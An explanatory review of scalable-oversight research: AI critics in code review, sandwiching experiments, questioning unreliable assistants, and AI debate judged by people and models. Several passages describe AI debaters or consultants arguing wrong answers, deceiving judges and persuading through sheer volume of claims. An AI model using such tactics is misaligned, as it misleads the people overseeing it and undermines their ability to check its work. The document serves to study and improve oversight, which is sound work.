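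The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. Part of the difference may also come from contractors believing false critiques. But the critiques probably revealed many real errors, since the contractors could examine each claim and rejected about three-quarters of the reports as too minor to matter much.

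None of the three experiments compared an AI system trained on assisted judgments with one trained on unassisted judgments. McAleese and colleagues call this comparison the ideal test but found it too expensive.

### Professional reviewers with an AI's review

Software companies have people review each other's code before using it, so code review is a good place to look for evidence on AI critics. The reviewers also have the relevant skills.

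In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues ran an experiment with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines, including faulty logic, duplicated code and misleading documentation. The developers completed 72 reviews, a third of them without help. In another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that the researchers had written to list every planted problem but presented as the work of an AI.

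| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Minutes spent (mean) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Minutes spent (median) | 37 | 42 | 50 |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With ChatGPT's help, the developers reported about 50% more problems but found no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the problems from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, other problems found by unassisted developers averaged 1.8, and other problems from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. ChatGPT missed a planted bug that made one program convert to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

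ChatGPT's reviews contained an average of 42% of the planted problems. If a developer alone finds half of them, and the two sets of findings are independent, together they would find 1 − 0.5 × 0.58, or 71%. Some overlap is natural, since both will find the easy problems, but developers with the reviews found no more than developers working alone.

The likely reason is that the developers focused on the code ChatGPT had commented on. Across all reviews, unassisted developers commented on 484 different lines, and those with ChatGPT's review commented on 371. Tufano and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers write their own review before reading the AI's. The same advice might have helped McAleese's contractors, who also started from the critic's comments.

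The reviews done with AI help took longer on average, though the differences weren't statistically significant. With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on time or on the number of bugs found.

AI models have become much better at finding bugs since then, so the complete review may now be the more relevant condition, at least for short programs. The developers kept its findings, and it doubled the share of planted problems they reported. But the complete review contained no false claims, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the developers would have noticed one. Little newer evidence of this kind seems to exist. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, a benchmark of AI code reviewers, used this experiment to warn against trusting AI reviews too much.

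Larger studies inside companies have measured review time, with conflicting results. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomized trial at Meta in which an AI wrote fixes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see these fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the fixes too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the code's author and collapsed them for the reviewer. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%. A shorter review is an improvement only if the reviewer still catches the bugs, which neither figure measures.

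### Reviewing code that AI wrote

By 2026, AI wrote so much code that many companies lacked time to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. They probably read less carefully because they had twice the work, though some of the changes may have needed no comment.

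AI review hasn't clearly solved this problem. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it were no less likely to struggle to keep up. This is only a correlation. Teams with the biggest backlogs may have been the most eager to adopt AI review, which would hide a benefit.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system Meta uses to estimate the risk of each code change. It can approve low-risk changes without human review after further checks. The median automated review took 35% less time than the median human review, but low-risk changes are presumably quicker to review anyway. The larger benefit may be that reviewers have more time for risky changes.

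Another approach is to tell reviewers where to look. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, compared AI and human review comments at Meta and found that the AI commented too much on style and too little on correctness, security and performance. Their tool, Spotlight, shows the reviewer only the few parts of a code change that most need attention. One AI pass proposes these parts, and a second discards those that fail any of five tests, such as whether the claim is correct and whether a senior engineer would accept it. In tests on past changes, Spotlight was much better than Meta's existing AI reviewer at deciding whether a change needed a comment, and it used a fifth as many tokens.

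Those tests used human reviewers' comments as the reference labels, so a real bug that Spotlight found and every human reviewer missed would count as a false alarm. This works well for building a tool that agrees with experienced reviewers, but poorly for testing whether the tool can improve on them. Spotlight also directs reviewers' attention on purpose, as ChatGPT's reviews did by accident in Tufano's experiment, so reviewers may be less likely to notice a bug in a part of the code that it leaves out.

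Reviewers also have to decide which AI comments to believe. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower rate than for changes suggested by people. Some of the rejected changes were presumably correct but not worth making.

Sorting useful comments from noise is itself hard. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), experienced software engineers labeled AI review comments and described the work as complex and time-consuming. In one comment, labeled "noise", an AI warned that a change to Django, a popular tool for building websites, might fail on versions of Python older than 2.7. The warning was accurate about Python, but it mattered only if that branch of Django still had to support such old versions, which a reviewer can't learn from the line of code alone.

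Comments about something that is missing can be the hardest to check. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that a program uses base 8 where it should use base 16, but may have to read the whole program to confirm that it never performs a certain check. Some of the 45 scientists in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had this problem when they judged AI reviews of published research papers. The AI reviewers had read the papers' code, which human reviewers rarely do, and found apparent errors in it, including one that would make a paper's core data wrong. One scientist thought an AI's criticism was probably correct but hadn't read all the code, so couldn't rule out that the missing check was somewhere else. Another scientist used an AI, Claude Code, to check an AI reviewer's claim.

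## Questioning an unreliable AI assistant

The developers who reviewed code with ChatGPT's help started from a finished review. A rater who can talk to an AI assistant can also ask about things like an unfamiliar term or a suspicious step. But the assistant's answers may also be wrong, and a rater who can't judge the original work may not be able to judge the explanations either.

### Studying a future problem now

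Sandwiching, the design Cotra proposed, lets researchers study this problem while experts are still more capable than AI and can check how well the non-experts did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model. They may use any method except consulting experts or reading what experts have written, and they stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. In the outer loop, experts check the result, researchers improve the method, and the non-experts try again.

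For example, people with no medical training might try to get sound health advice from a model by accepting only the answers that it gives consistently and with plausible reasons. This could work, but the model could also be consistently recommending a treatment that doctors abandoned decades ago, and the non-experts couldn't tell. Everyone would be in the same position with a model that knew more than any doctor. In the experiment, a doctor can find the mistake before anyone follows the advice. The goal is a method dependable enough that non-experts succeed on the first attempt, because no expert could correct them if the model knew more than all experts.

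The rehearsal is still easier than the real problem in one way, because experts have usually written about the subjects they understand, and the model has probably trained on what they wrote.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software but can't fully specify it or reliably check what the model produces.

### Exam questions and unread stories

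Bowman and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried a simplified version. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with answer keys took the place of experts. The questions came from two datasets:

- MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Most people lack the specialized knowledge that many of them require.
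- QuALITY is the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues later used. Its passages would take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question.

The participants mainly lacked expertise on MMLU and time on QuALITY. Each task had five participants, who answered 100 questions with the model's help and a different 100 without it. They learned the correct answer after each question. The model was a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Participants could reset the conversation at any time, which was useful because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes.

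| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or people with unlimited time (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model scored about 10 points or more above both people alone and the model alone. These figures exclude the best of the five participants on each task, who scored 84% (MMLU) and 89% (QuALITY) without help. Excluding them made sense because sandwiching needs people who know less than the model, but both did better alone than the other participants averaged with the model.

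The participants developed some sensible techniques. In one law question, a farmer sold land on the condition that any later lots be at least two acres and used only for single-family homes. The question asked for the legal name of this condition. One participant had the model define the options and say which one fitted, then reset the conversation and asked the original question. The model correctly answered "negative covenant" both times.

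The same technique failed on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The participant reset the conversation twice and asked about two of the options separately. The model confidently rejected both and favored democratic or "participative" leadership, so the participant chose "democratic". The right answer was "authoritarian", one of the two options the model had rejected. Resetting can expose made-up answers that change each time, but it doesn't help much when the model keeps making the same mistake.

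Help from the model also made people more confident, and sometimes overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but was right on only 81% of those questions.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues suggested that careful questioning contributed to the improvement. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found reasons to doubt this. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they got the answer right and 5.60 when they got it wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A longer version, also titled *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports a larger difference in a replication with a stronger model (3.61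 messages versus 5.80).

They infer that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. The message counts can't establish this, because people send more messages about hard questions and also get more of them wrong. Longer conversations would therefore be correlated with wrong answers even if every message helped. But the strategy could account for the whole improvement on MMLU.

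Suppose that a person either knows the answer or guesses among the four choices. Someone who knows a share k of the answers will score k + (1 − k)/4. The participants scored 57.2% alone, which makes k about 43%. If they answer those questions themselves and copy the model on the rest, and the model's accuracy is m, their score is

k + (1 − k)m

With m at 57.2%, this is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 75.6%. The participants actually scored 75.4%.

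Out of 100 questions, this imaginary person answers 43 from knowledge and copies the model's answers to the other 57. About 33 of the copied answers are right and 24 are wrong. Together, the person and the model score 18 points higher than either does alone, even though the person never catches a mistake by examining the model's answers.

The close match is probably partly luck. The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate on questions the person knows and questions the person doesn't. If the model does worse on the questions people find hard, copying its answers would give a score below 75.6%, and the participants must have added something by questioning the model.

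The gain over the model alone is k(1 − m), which shrinks as the model improves. With k still at 43%:

| Model's accuracy | Person and model together | Gain over the model |
|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 75.6% | 18.4 points |
| 75% | 85.7% | 10.7 points |
| 90% | 94.3% | 4.3 points |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 points |

The gain also shrinks as questions get harder. If people know only 5% of the answers, they raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. The strategy therefore helps least when the model is very capable and the rater knows very little, which is the situation that worries researchers most.

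Two theoretical papers find related limits on complementarity, in which people and AI together are more accurate than either alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) finds that combining their judgments by confidence can achieve this only if their errors aren't too closely correlated, and that the limit becomes stricter as both get more accurate. If both are right 80% of the time, the correlation has to be below 0.8, and if both are nearly perfect, it has to be close to zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who fail to allow for the overlap between the AI's knowledge and their own. They can still improve on a moderately capable AI if the overlap is small, but a very capable AI does better without them.

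On QuALITY, by contrast, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between the number of messages and accuracy (4.53 messages for right answers and 4.54 for wrong ones). They point out that participants couldn't already know the answers to questions about a story they hadn't read. Participants often asked the model for a quotation, searched the story for it and read the lines around it. An ordinary reader can check a quotation this way but can't check a legal definition without a source. Participants scored 76.8% on QuALITY, somewhat more than the 72% or so that the formula above gives, although with only 100 questions the difference could be chance. Questioning the model may therefore have helped people who lacked time more than it helped people who lacked expertise.

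### When people know almost none of the answers

Recchia and colleagues next used questions that people could hardly answer from their own knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of the four correctly.

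Participants first gave their own answer, then questioned the model, then answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. The instructions taught them the techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful and told them not to search the web. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
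| People before any help | 55% |
| Model alone | 75% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both answers | 73% |

People who only questioned the model did significantly worse than the model alone. Those who also read the arguments didn't do significantly better or worse than either the model alone or the first group.

Across both groups, people were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. But their overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have been wrong on about 100 of the 576 questions that it had got right, which means they introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

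Of the 72 corrections, 20 took little investigation because GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer when the participant talked to it. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking in several different ways. So some people can find mistakes by questioning a model, though Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

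Answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest also works badly if you misjudge which ones you know. When participants said they were doing more than guessing, their first answers were right only 60% of the time. Even on those questions, they would have done better by copying the model.

The arguments for both sides did seem to help when the model was wrong. People who had read them were significantly more accurate on those questions, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Such an effect is easy to miss in overall accuracy, because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures people's accuracy separately on items the AI gets right and items it gets wrong, because assistance can raise one and lower the other without changing the total.

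### Research that strengthened wrong answers

Seven minutes of conversation with GPT-3.5 gave people little chance to check anything, so the second experiment gave them more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, they first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI, they gave a final estimate.

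Half of the participants also got AI research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into. One item asked for a Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed by one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 translated the first as "cry" and the second as "scream". Its guidance sensibly suggested looking up both words, and also looking for "nuances or idiomatic expressions" that might matter, which is harder for someone who doesn't know the language.

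Participants were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. The difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but scores varied so little that the guidance is unlikely to have helped by more than about a percentage point on these questions. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with guidance did significantly worse (72% versus 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, for which Recchia and colleagues changed the instructions and paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

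They also recruited ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer. This group also averaged 73%, but its scores were much more spread out. Two people scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%. People who saw GPT-4's answer mostly scored close to GPT-4's own 75%, as we would expect if they tended to follow it. This comparison is limited, though, because the group without AI answers had only ten people and wasn't part of the randomized experiment.

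The most worrying result is that participants became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers when they read them, and on average more confident again after trying to verify them. Trying to verify answers was still of some use, because it raised participants' confidence less in wrong answers than in right ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. When many participants found nothing against the answer, they took that as support for it. One of them, who had accepted a wrong answer about evidence law, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

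Some increase in confidence would be reasonable, though. Suppose that the AI is right 75% of the time, and that research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a right one. If someone's research turns up nothing against the answer, the chance that it is right becomes

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 0.79

A careful person should therefore become 4 points more confident, even when the answer is wrong. If research exposed nine wrong answers in ten, the same calculation would give 97% confidence. The mistake is to treat a weak search as a strong one, and these searches were probably weak. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions in the guidance were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

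The experiment doesn't show how much of the increase in confidence was reasonable in this sense and how much came from deference to the AI. A separate study of self-diagnosis, *What's the Difference?* (2026), gives clearer evidence of bias. People became more confident in their own diagnosis when an AI agreed with it, but hardly less confident when it disagreed. Neither deference to the AI nor distrust of it would alone produce this imbalance.

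If confirmation bias is part of the problem, a rater who sees the AI's answer first may spend the next 20 minutes gathering support for it. Hiding the answer might help, but Recchia and colleagues point out that raters can often guess what the AI would say. For example, people asked to check a powerful model's claim that it is safe already know its answer, and they may well be inclined to believe it.

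### What assistance has to beat

Studies of AI assistance often compare a new method with consultancy, in which one AI argues to the judge for a single answer. The researchers assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues want researchers to also use open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it would itself give. Both groups in their second experiment received open consultancy, and one group also received the guidance.

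A failed method can look successful, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose an AI would answer 75% of questions correctly if asked directly. A judge who always believes the AI would score 50% in ordinary consultancy, where half of the assigned answers are wrong, and 75% in open consultancy, where the AI argues for the answer it chose. If judges using a new method score 70%, the method looks 20 points better than ordinary consultancy but is 5 points worse than accepting the AI's own answers.

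Ordinary consultancy remains useful for measuring whether judges can resist persuasive arguments for wrong answers, because it gives them many such arguments. Open consultancy gives them fewer as the AI improves, which is another reason to report judges' accuracy separately for cases where the AI is wrong.

In a stricter form of open consultancy, the AI is trained to make its arguments as convincing as possible. Recchia and colleagues used the easier form, without this training, and neither method they tested clearly beat it.

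Recchia and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI assistance can work. Their methods were simple, their participants were laypeople, and the questions had only two possible answers. The models dated from 2023, and a current model would probably write much better research guidance. But it would also be right more often, so people would have more reason to defer to it and its remaining mistakes would be harder to find. They therefore want tests in which the questions get harder as the models improve. When their paper appeared in March 2026, they knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model in which any method had beaten open consultancy.

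## Two AI systems arguing before a human judge

Recchia and colleagues found that people who read an argument for each answer before questioning GPT-3.5 did better on the questions it had got wrong. But GPT-3.5 wrote both arguments in advance, and neither included a rebuttal of the other. In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers, each can rebut the other's arguments, and a person picks the winner.

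### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI on questions that are too hard for the people judging the answers. Two copies of an AI system each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser by the same amount, so each copy gains by exposing the other's mistakes. After training, developers can simply ask the AI for its answer.

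"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters answering the question of where to go on vacation. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer. The first debater then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge hadn't considered, so Alaska is now ahead. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If the first debater has no answer, Bali wins.

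The judge never needs a full list of the pros and cons of either place, because each debater picks the point that most weakens the other's case. Debaters can't start over with a new place, so one who switched to Hawaii at this stage should lose, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

The second debater might be lying about the two weeks, and a judge who knows nothing about passports might not notice. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". For example, the first debater could quote the passport office, and the second would then need another lie to explain the quotation away. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training will favor it even on questions the judge couldn't answer. Irving and colleagues say the claim has to be tested in each particular setting.

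Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. But experiments usually assign one of them a wrong answer to test whether the judge picks the correct one.

### How far a weak judge might reach

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The analogy treats the judge as a computer with a modest amount of time. Working alone, the judge can solve the class of problems called P. If an AI provides an answer to check, such as the factors of a large number, the judge can handle the class NP, which most researchers believe is larger. If two debaters play perfectly over many rounds, the judge can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer with modest memory could solve given enormous time.

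For example, suppose an AI states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't test a trillion of them. The AI has to give counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and these must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent picks a half with a wrong count. The AI then splits that half in the same way. After 40 splits only one number is left, and the judge tests it.

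The judge settled a question about a trillion numbers by adding counts and testing whether one number was prime. But the opponent had to identify which half's count was wrong each time, so it had to be able to count the primes itself.

Irving and colleagues worried that a human judge who already believes a falsehood might not accept any argument against it, but their own experiment used an AI judge. It saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and when those pixels were random, it identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels. When the dishonest debater had to name its false digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Without that requirement, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%.

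### Stories the judge hasn't read

The debaters in that experiment could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them, and most successful experiments with human judges have had a similar safeguard. In the earliest experiments with human judges, debate didn't help. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* (Alicia Parrish and colleagues, 2022) tested short debates on questions from QuALITY, the dataset that Bowman and Wen also used, and a second paper found that two turns didn't help either.

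In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges. The debaters read a science fiction story of about 6,300 tokens. The judge, who could not see the story, chose between two answers to a question about it. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software verified and highlighted. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost a small number of points for each extra round.

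The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one person argues for an assigned answer. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Guessing would have scored about 50%, and the researchers estimated the best achievable score at about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter (2.7 rounds versus 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5% versus 5.8%).

The 10-point difference is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy four months into the project, when the group of participants had changed somewhat. Their analysis of the mistakes is probably more informative. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could have quoted it.

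The most common problem in debates that judges got wrong was that the honest debater didn't use the best evidence, which happened in 46% of them. In a third of them, the judge stopped too early, either after one round or right after changing sides, and so heard a claim without the reply. This may be why Parrish's short debates didn't help.

Judges were no more accurate after debates between copies of GPT-4 (78%) than after consultancy with GPT-4 (80%). GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. It also repeated itself, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates had already appeared.

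Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better arguments out of AI debaters by having GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a model that hadn't seen the story pick the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds and 900 words in total. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. People who could question the debaters did no better than people who read a finished transcript, which takes much less organizing.

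Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI was, this time with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. This result matters more for the future of debate than the 88% figure, because training on approval pushes an AI to become more persuasive. But it comes from one kind of question, and from models whose earlier training had made them tend to be honest.

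All of these judges lacked access to the story but could have answered the questions if they had read it. A good debater gave them the few sentences they needed. Because the software verified quotations, debaters could mislead judges only through which passages they chose and how they interpreted them. Khan and colleagues expect that without verification, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot and the judge couldn't tell. Verified quotations may also help less when the judge lacks expertise, since far fewer people can understand a line from a mathematical proof than a sentence from a short story.

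### Facts people think they know

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people often have strong opinions. Thirty-four people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics judged whether claims were true, such as one comparing homemade masks with surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources that the researchers had supplied. Participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterward, but stayed about the same with consultancy (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

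Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for skeptics. The abstract's claim that debate helped the mainstream group most is based on its advantage over consultancy, which was 15.2 points for that group and 4.7 for skeptics. These advantages differ mainly because consultancy made the mainstream group less accurate (63.4% to 55.9%) and the skeptics somewhat more accurate (59.3% to 64.3%). People in the mainstream group abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates.

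*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total, each of whom judged a single item. The items covered subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to three turns of 100 words.

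One item asked whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. The honest debater brought up Concorde, which carried paying passengers from 1976. The other insisted that supersonic airliners had never really worked: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so they had to decide which debater to believe.

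Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate. Nineteen of them switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Most of the improvement came from people who had started with a false belief about the general subject, such as that nobody has built a supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after), but it raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%.

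The improvement with debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the final accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 people) isn't reliably better than a coin flip. With groups this small, the difference from consultancy's 48.8% could also be chance.

| Study | Debaters | Questions | Accuracy with consultancy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Unread stories | 74% | 84% |
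| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Unread stories | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Unread stories | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | COVID-19 claims | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Science and technology | 49% | 58% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change their existing beliefs. Their debates also had no verified quotations, and it is hard to separate the effect of that from the effect of the judges' beliefs.

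### What the comparison with consultancy measures

In four of the five rows, debate beats consultancy by roughly 10 points. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell true answers from false ones and the AI argues equally well for both. This design also makes the comparison with debate fair, since each answer gets the same amount of advocacy. But an ordinary AI model doesn't argue for a wrong answer half the time, so Recchia and colleagues also want comparisons with open consultancy.

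Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. When GPT-4o argued for the truth in consultancy, people's final verdicts were right 84% of the time. When it argued for a falsehood, they were right 37% of the time. If an AI picks its own side and is right a share c of the time, people's accuracy should be about

84c + 37(1 − c)

With c at 0.5, this is about 60%, close to the reported result. It reaches debate's 70% when c is about 0.7, and it is about 79% when c is 0.9. So a consultant that chose its own side would only have to be right about 70% of the time to match debate, assuming people trusted it just as much. Debate would still protect people better when the consultant was wrong, and those are the cases that training on human feedback is supposed to correct.

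In some of the tests in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the AI chose which answer to defend instead of being assigned one. Judges still accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy, but those judges were AI models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that an ordinary user deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy, so consultancy is a realistic alternative to debate as well as a convenient one.

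### Persuasion by one AI and by two

AI models have become much better at arguing since GPT-4 failed to fool its judges in 2023. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Each persuader chatted by text with members of the public about a British policy. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In a later experiment, it also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

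The AI won mostly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and it made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

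A rater who hears from a single AI can have trouble telling whether to trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five difficult reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an adviser with a perfect record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people were no more likely to follow the accurate adviser. Raters on hard tasks seldom get such feedback, because nobody has the answers yet.

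Both sides in a debate have the same persuasive skill, so the result depends on whether an AI argues better for the truth than an equal opponent argues for a falsehood, not on whether AI argues better than people. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants heard one persuader at a time and the policy questions had no correct answer. Jones and colleagues found only limited signs that true answers were easier to argue for, but no one argued against the false claims in their study either. If truth has little advantage by itself, debate depends heavily on the honest side's rebuttals.

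The finding about volume does apply to debate, because a debater who can make 37 claims gives the opponent and the judge more than they can check. Michael and Khan each prevented this with length limits. Irving and colleagues also wanted a single misleading claim to lose the debate, which would make every extra false claim a risk. They admitted that a judge might be reluctant to apply this rule against a debater whose other points were convincing.

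### Panels and AI judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They grouped people who had judged the same debate into threes and took the majority verdict. Majorities were right 43% of the time before the debates and 63% afterward, or 65% when votes were weighted by confidence. The post-debate figures are about what majority voting would produce with three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time. In groups that talked for 3 to 10 minutes after a debate, discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after.

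Irving and colleagues expected a reward model to judge most debates in training, as in ordinary RLHF, but many later experiments have simply used an AI judge. An AI judge can stand in for people by supplying the verdicts that debaters train on, or by helping researchers predict how people would respond. It might do one well and the other badly.

Khan's AI judges were 48% accurate unaided, 54% with consultancy and 76% with debate, the same order as for people. But consultancy raised the AI judges' accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 18 for people, so a researcher who had tested only AI judges would have thought it nearly useless.

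Carro's AI judges differed from people even more. Most of them could already answer the questions correctly before the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to believe something false about the general subject, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, whereas people who really held such beliefs became much more accurate. An AI model told to believe something may just be following instructions, so it's a poor guide to how people change their minds.

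The paper's title therefore somewhat understates how well the AI models did. The leading models scored well above the human judges, mostly because they started with more knowledge. That doesn't show how they would do on questions they couldn't already answer. Kenton and colleagues found that debate reliably helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Without such a text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

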